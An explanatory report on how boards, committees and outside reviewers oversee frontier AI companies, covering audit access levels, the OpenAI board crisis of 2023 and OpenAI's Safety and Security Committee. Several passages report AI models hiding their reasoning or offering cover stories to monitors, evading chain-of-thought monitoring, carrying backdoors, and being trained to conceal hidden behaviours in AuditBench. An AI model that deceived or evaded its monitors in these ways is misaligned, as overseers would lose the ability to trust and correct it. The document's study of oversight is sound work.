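# Technical expertise and internal access in the oversight of frontier AI companies

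## What overseers need to know and how they can find out

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Company executives decide how much testing a new model needs, which safeguards to put around it and when to release it. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check those decisions without running the company. Overseers need enough technical knowledge to judge what the company tells them and enough access to find out what it has not told them, but many have had only one of the two.

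On paper, the board of directors is the strongest overseer. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest plans. American law also gives directors a duty to monitor the company, and that duty was at issue in a court case over Boeing's 737 MAX. But most directors work part-time and have other jobs. A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject, such as audit or safety, with whatever powers the full board gives them. A trustee holds a power to serve a purpose or other people, not to make a profit. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have no financial stake in the company but can appoint directors to its board.

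An outside reviewer is a researcher or organisation that examines a model or a company and reports on it, usually without a vote on any decision. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), companies tend to grant these reviewers non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

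### From training to release

Engineers train a frontier model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data. They then refine its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. Evaluation follows in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. Staff first assess what dangerous things the model can do, then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside reviewers can help with either stage. The company usually has a safety framework, a document that sets out what it must test and which safeguards it needs as its models grow more capable.

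AI companies deploy models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. Employees may have the system write code, run experiments or analyse data. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and the company may give it permissions no customer would get, such as the ability to launch training runs. Internal systems also change continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that customers require of a public product. Training, testing, use and release therefore only roughly follow that order. An overseer who first examines a model when the company wants to release it may be examining one that employees have already used for months.

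### Expertise, access and authority

Technical expertise is the ability to judge evidence about a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards without relying on the company's interpretation. Operational access is the ability to see for oneself how the company works, through its staff, documents, logs, systems and unreleased models. Authority is the power to make the company act, for example to delay a release or remove an executive.

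Overseers need technical expertise, internal access and authority. Without expertise, an overseer can read the full evaluation report and not notice that the test was too easy. A skilled engineer without access can ask management good questions but has to trust the answers. An overseer with expertise and access but no authority can be right that a model shouldn't be released and still be unable to stop the release.

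Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents, programs built on its own model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A second program, the monitor, reads what the agents do and flags misconduct. Management tells the board's safety committee in good faith that the monitor catches 90% of misconduct, because staff planted bad behaviour in the activity it reads and it flagged nine cases in ten. But the monitor reads only 60% of what the agents do, and the rest happens on systems that aren't connected to it. If agents misbehave at the same rate everywhere, the monitor catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all misconduct. The committee thinks the company misses 100 of every 1,000 bad acts, but it actually misses 460, including 400 on the unconnected systems. If agents misbehave more on those systems, the monitor catches less than 54%.

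A director who has worked with such systems will ask "90% of what?", but expertise alone won't reveal that the monitor reads only 60% of the systems on which agents run. Somebody has to compare the list of those systems with the list of systems the monitor reads, and both lists are inside the company. Management may never have made the comparison, so the figure could be missing without anyone having lied. Once the committee has the number, it still needs authority to get the other 40% connected to the monitor, or to have the agents there switched off in the meantime.

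### Degrees of access

The least a company can offer its overseers is a summary from management, such as a briefing, slides, or a page in the board papers. Overseers then learn what executives consider important, which in the hypothetical case is the 90% figure.

Full documents are better than management's summary. These are the evaluation reports, the incident records and the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch, and an appendix may list what the monitor covers. An overseer can use them to check the summary against what staff wrote, but they are much less help in checking whether staff recorded their work accurately.

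An overseer can learn a lot from private conversations with employees. For example, the engineer who built the monitor for a company's AI agents knows which systems it misses, and may well tell a director who asks with no manager in the room. Access to logs and systems goes further, because the overseer can count the agents' sessions and compare them with the monitor's records without having to take anyone's word. The deepest level is access to the unreleased model. An overseer, or more likely a specialist working for one, can try to make the model misbehave and check whether the monitor detects it.

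*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that, under their professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to a company's records, systems and staff. Outsiders get far less access. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for them, each combining several kinds of access.

| Level | Time and access | What reviewers can detect | What they can still miss |
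|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, written statements from the company, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
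| 3. High | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

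The gap in the invented monitor would probably survive a level 1 review, because the reviewers accept most of the company's statements without checking them. It might also survive a level 2 review if the sampled logs all came from systems that the monitor covers. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 review, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for the higher levels. Security and staff time are more serious objections than the price, which is trivial for companies of this size.

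### Why querying a model is not enough

How much a reviewer can learn about a model depends on how much access the company gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, a reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the values it computes as it works) and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documents and the company's own test results.

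Their main argument is that a single bad answer proves a failure exists, but even a thousand good answers are weak evidence that there are none, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, for instance, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Black-box access also hides the parts of a system, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it. A company that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

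Reviewers with white-box access can also calculate which changes to an input push the model hardest towards failure, and retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that safety training had suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, reviewers can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If they search the model's internal signals and cannot tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users in this way.

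Companies worry that giving outside reviewers internal access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues respond that reviewers can run white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or work on site in secure rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They also say employees may be a bigger risk to secrets, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends plain querying as the minimum for an informative audit, noting that it works on any model and shows how the system would behave in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) refines the argument for deeper access by treating access to the model, information about it, and time as separate things. White-box access is not much use to a team with only a few days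 to work, and time is often very short. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered a model's internals helped an AI investigator less than the best tool that did neither. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them to be much less open about it. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. Success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a helper model that wrote many varied fragments of text for the target to continue. The tools that used internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets but made almost no difference on some harder ones, and one of them lowered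 the overall rate to 22.3%.

Sometimes a tool turned up the right evidence and the investigator still failed, because it used the tool too little, could not separate signal from noise, or did not draw the right hypothesis from the evidence. The investigator was a fairly small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human experts might do better. Even so, these failures look like a case of having access without the skill to use it. The results do not overturn Casper and colleagues' argument that queries cannot rule out a failure, because the best black-box tool still missed in more than four out of ten attempts, and its advantage mostly vanished against the models best trained in concealment.

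None of these methods, inside the model or outside it, would have found the gap in the hypothetical monitor, because it came from how the company had connected its systems. Problems like this are why Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to examine whole companies and not just models.

### Why power follows information

Two economic models explain why it matters what directors can see, even though they can say no to management.

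Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal and an agent, and one of their examples is a board and its management. The two sides face several projects that neither can tell apart at first. The board learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and management does so with probability e. Learning takes effort for both. Each side has a preferred project. The board gains B from its own preferred project but on average only αB from management's, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Some projects are bad enough that neither side would choose one without knowing what the projects are worth.

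An informed board picks its own favourite. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management proposes, because the proposal is worth something and a blind choice could be much worse. The board's expected payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs the board to inform itself. The middle term is rubber-stamping. With probability (1 − E)·e management has real authority, although the board has never given up any of its formal powers. Anything that lowers E pushes in the same direction. Aghion and Tirole work through overload, where a board has too many matters to look into, and urgency, where it has too little time. Directors who wait for the documents before they get involved, they remark in a footnote, usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

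In this model, close checking has a drawback, because management puts less effort into finding good projects when it expects the board to overrule it. An ignorant board also has an alternative to rubber-stamping, which matters a good deal for safety. The rubber-stamping result assumes that management's proposal never leaves the board worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole show in another footnote that if one of the plausible projects would do real harm, a board that knows nothing can refuse to approve anything until management produces evidence that rules that project out. This works only if the information is "hard", meaning that the board can verify it. Technical expertise seems to matter here, because an evaluation report that a director cannot check is closer to a recommendation than to hard information.

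The second model, from *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), is about what management will choose to tell the board. The board advises the chief executive and also monitors them, which means choosing the project in their place. It does both jobs better when the chief executive shares what they know. The chief executive likes the advice but loses a private benefit, b, whenever the board takes over. A board's independence, I, ranges from 0 to 1. More independent boards find monitoring easier and so do more of it.

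The working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005), has the algebra. Write V for the uncertainty about the best project if the chief executive stays silent, and v for the smaller uncertainty that remains once they have told the board what they know and heard its advice. Talking improves the advice by V − v. It also raises the chance that the board takes over by I·v, and a takeover by an informed board brings the chief executive a better-informed choice, worth v, at the cost of b. So the chief executive talks only if

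(V − v) + I·v·(v − b) ≥ 0.

When b is larger than v, the second term is negative and becomes more negative as the board becomes more independent. The chief executive therefore tells the board everything up to a cut-off of I = (V − v) / (v·(b − v)), and nothing beyond it. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that the chief executive keeps informed.

How far this supports friendly boards depends on where the board gets its information. In the model, the chief executive's silence matters only when nobody else can inform the board, which happens with probability c. If c is high enough, shareholders never choose a strict board from which the chief executive withholds information, though such a board can be the better choice when c is lower. Interviews with staff, logs and direct tests of AI models are all ways to lower c, and without them a strict board could know less than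 a friendly one.

Adams and Ferreira's model simplifies how real boards work. Chief executives more often disclose part of what they know than all or none of it, and the model's directors serve shareholders rather than the public. Adams and Ferreira say it would be hard to test how much managers share with their boards. They also assume that a board would not gain from punishing a chief executive who withholds information, partly because directors with limited time may not know what information they need. A director with technical expertise is more likely to know what information is needed.

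### Models that stay inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, predicted that AI companies would first use their most advanced future systems internally. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, they said, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

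The article relies on anonymous sources and contains no test results, so it is hard to judge from it how large the gap is. It is public knowledge that there is a gap, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models.

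When a company releases a model, overseers can read in the news about users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analyses. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. A reviewer who tests the public product is now testing a weaker system with more safeguards than the one used internally. Some of Mills's sources add that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or offered a cover story to satisfy human monitors. If so, even a transcript from inside the company may mislead overseers.

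If a company never releases a model, a committee has no launch to postpone. The remaining decisions are whether to train the model, who inside the company may use it, and what permissions its agents get. Executives can make all of these decisions without anyone outside the company noticing.

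## OpenAI's board before and during November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had almost complete legal power over the company, but the outside directors said it had little reliable information about what the company was doing. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

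### Six directors and their powers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. By November 2023 the board had six members, three of them executives. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

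The board's six members chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and no shareholder could outvote them. OpenAI warned investors in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the nonprofit's subsidiary but had no board seat.

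The board had technical expertise, but most of it belonged to executives. Sutskever, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, and Brockman, an engineer, both worked alongside Altman, whom the board was supposed to oversee. Of the outsiders, D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, and Toner knew enough to be sceptical of OpenAI's safety testing. She testified in court that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the methods of OpenAI's internal safety panel had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

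The independent directors had much less operational access. Ilya Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and that he had not dealt frequently with either her or Toner in 2023 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). When OpenAI's lawyer asked how familiar the two directors were with the company's operations, he said they "seemed to have some familiarity" but that he found it hard to judge.

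Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, which changed the balance on the board. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### What the outside directors say they were not told

Toner described the board's complaints in a podcast interview in May 2024. Two years later she and several others testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a trial in Oakland, California, in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Several of these witnesses have interests of their own. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now run rival AI companies, and Sutskever still has a financial stake in OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until early 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of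 his children.

One complaint was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Toner said in both 2024 and 2026 that nobody had told the board beforehand and that she found out from Twitter. Robertson and colleagues quote her as saying that she wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that this led her to believe Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Zilis confirmed that the whole board had objected to the lack of communication.

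Bret Taylor and Larry Summers answered this complaint in *The Economist* in May 2024. Taylor had become the board's chair after Altman's return, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, had joined with him. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that its underlying model had been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable argument that the launch added little technical risk, and boards don't usually approve every product, but neither point explains why directors had to learn of the launch from social media.

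Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund OpenAI had announced in 2021, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Keach Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, an article for *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the directors got their first hint of a problem when one of them overheard a conversation about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. It then took them months of questions to establish who owned it. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, and that he earned no fees or profits from it. He gave up ownership in 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the directors could not have assessed a possible conflict of interest that they didn't know about.

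Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. Hagey gives an example from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, the company's next large model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. In this case, an outside director had enough expertise to ask for the right document, and management produced it.

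McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she told the court, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." One of her examples concerned a paper Toner published in October 2023 that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman then lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. This example had nothing to do with technology, and the directors could check it by talking to each other. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave.

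### India and GPT-4 Turbo

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors. Accounts of Altman's dismissal often treat two disputes about the DSB as one.

In 2022 Microsoft released a test version of GPT-4 to users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Microsoft was the one that skipped the review, so the complaint against Altman in this case is that he did not tell the board. TechCrunch's report on the trial lists the Indian release among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him.

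The other dispute is about what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the review anyway as a precaution. She said no when asked whether Altman had told her the truth.

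According to Murati, users in India got a model that the DSB had not reviewed, while GPT-4 Turbo did go through a review. Musk's side paid David Schizer, a law professor, to testify about how nonprofits should be run. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. Murati's testimony contradicts the first assumption, but Schizer's point still applies to the false statement, if Altman made it.

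A lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI. Schizer said he didn't need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. That seems right, and a director can insist on truthful answers about whether a review took place without any technical knowledge. But the director does need some to judge whether the review was any good.

### The memo

Toner testified that the events leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. After several conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. According to the deposition transcript, he thinks the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.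 Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave a similar reason in 2024 for telling almost nobody except the directors' lawyers in advance. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

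Most or all of the screenshots in the main memo came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the document with Sutskever and asked which of its claims he had checked. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, to a colleague Murati had cited on why Altman left an earlier job, or to an employee the memo names as present at meetings between Altman and Murati. "It didn't occur to me," he said, explaining that he had fully believed what Murati told him. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever doesn't know whether anyone interviewed them.

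Some of Sutskever's complaints were first-hand, for example that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. On much of the rest, the board had less evidence than it appeared to have. The directors were hearing similar things from Sutskever and Murati, two of OpenAI's most senior executives, but wherever Sutskever was repeating Murati, his account did not independently corroborate hers.

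For example, there was presumably a record of whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and Kwon could have told the directors what legal advice he had given. Sutskever was both a director and the chief scientist, but he said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the review had taken place. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on it, but he knew it "through secondhand knowledge". He still considers such knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

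Directors can normally inspect a company's records, but if these directors had asked for the DSB's files or an interview with Kwon, they might well have alerted Altman. They relied on informal sources because they didn't trust the formal ones, and keeping those sources secret made it hard to verify what they said. A standing arrangement for the safety panel to send its decisions straight to the independent directors would have avoided this problem, because nobody would have had to ask. Without one, they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, the fund from a dinner party and India from a chance meeting in a hallway. They could easily have missed all three, and they couldn't estimate how many similar matters they had missed.

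### The dismissal and its reversal

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. They made Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. According to Fortune (2026), Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

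Sutskever recalled a meeting after Altman's dismissal at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, but Sutskever's own answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

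Murati began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). By late Tuesday, 21 November, the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him.

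Nobody had overruled the board or shown that it lacked the right to act. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority assumes that people will carry out a board's decision, so a board that knows enough gets its way. But OpenAI's employees could refuse, and they could leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Zilis recalled in court that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them". Staff also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

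The board might have kept more support if it had explained itself. Murati criticised Altman heavily in her testimony, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also said she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She told the court that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Hagey's reporting suggests that the directors stayed silent partly because they felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati herself, and sources who had spoken in confidence were of little help in persuading 770 people.

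Sutskever also changed sides and signed the employees' letter. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. He was the chief scientist and worked among them, yet he misjudged their reaction, so directors who came in for board meetings had little chance of predicting the revolt. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Knowledge of AI would not have made up for that inexperience. The directors needed a successor whom staff would accept and a public case that did not depend on anonymous witnesses.

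### The WilmerHale review and the replies

As part of the settlement, the new board set up a special committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation of the dismissal, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

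The breakdown in trust that the review found is hard to separate from concerns about AI safety, because some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews. A director can lose trust in a chief executive for misdescribing a review without believing that the model is dangerous. Still, people sometimes cite the review's finding as proof that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. For example, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) contrasts the breakdown in trust with safety concerns. The published summary does not address the directors' specific allegations, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Toner said about the DSB.

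The weight the review deserves is also uncertain because OpenAI published only the summary. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

In their *Economist* article, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's version of events. They relied on WilmerHale's findings and wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in their own dealings with him. At the trial in May 2026, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", according to *Live updates*, a record of the proceedings by the local television station KTVU. He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, and under cross-examination he agreed there had been "a breakdown of trust"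 and spoke of a big difference of opinion. OpenAI's side also called Zico Kolter, who joined the board in 2024 and testified that he had not seen the company put profit before safety.

Altman and the directors agree that the directors stopped trusting him, but they disagree about whether he meant to mislead them. For oversight, his intention may matter less than the result, because a board that learns of a skipped safety review by accident is badly informed whether someone hid it or forgot to mention it. Intention matters much more to the decision to dismiss him, because an honest but careless chief executive might have improved under stricter reporting rules, while a deceptive one would have looked for ways around them.

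### The verdict

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find for them, concluding that Musk had filed too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal.

Because the case was decided on timing, the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury was also not asked to decide whether Altman had misled the directors, whether he had told Murati the truth about GPT-4 Turbo, or whether the board had been right to dismiss him. Musk's lawyers had used the former directors' testimony mainly to attack Altman's credibility and to argue that the nonprofit no longer controlled its business.

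## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: members, powers and information

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It began as an advisory group that included Altman, and has since gained the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. It is less clear how much the committee can find out for itself, partly because OpenAI has not published the contracts that govern the committee's approval rights and resources.

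### From advisers to an independent committee

OpenAI's first committee included four directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist, the head of security and the head of the preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June.

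This committee had plenty of technical expertise and operational access but very little independence. Its employee members ran much of the work under review and reported to the chief executive, Sam Altman, who also sat on the committee. Altman could help write its recommendations and then vote on them as a director.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee in August. According to OpenAI (2024), his research includes the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team developed an automated way to find inputs that get past a language model's safeguards. He was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security startup.

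In September 2024 the committee finished its review and became an independent oversight committee under Kolter. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was leaving the committee and that it would gain the power to delay launches as well as make recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) does not list Taylor or any of the employees as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and it would have "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams. It had already reviewed the test results for o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

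| Member from September 2024 | Background | Director of OpenAI's for-profit company? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning professor who studies the robustness and safety of AI models | No, but he may observe its board meetings |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Yes |
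| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Yes |

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee still had four members in November 2025. D'Angelo can follow an engineering argument, and Nakasone knows a lot about how attackers break into computer systems. But only Kolter had made his career in machine learning research, so the others probably had to rely on him when the evidence was about a model's behaviour.

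Safety evidence can be hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to better concealment rather than better behaviour. OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other tests show improved behaviour. An overseer has to notice that concealment could explain some of the fall in flags, then judge how much. Kolter could do that, but a lawyer or a general might need someone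 to point out the connection. A second AI researcher, Paul Christiano, joined the committee the week after Astra's release.

### What the 2025 agreements give the committee

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. It also kept about 26% of the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The fullest public versions of these commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, and the Delaware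 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The committee remains part of the Foundation, outside the PBC. It oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This discretion matters because the thresholds cover only extreme harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee also considers how chatbots affect people's mental health. The committee could hold back a chatbot because of those effects, even though no threshold covers them.

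Under the memorandum, the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. They also make those powers harder to take away. The committee's authority came from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and a board can normally change its own resolutions. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about the memorandum.

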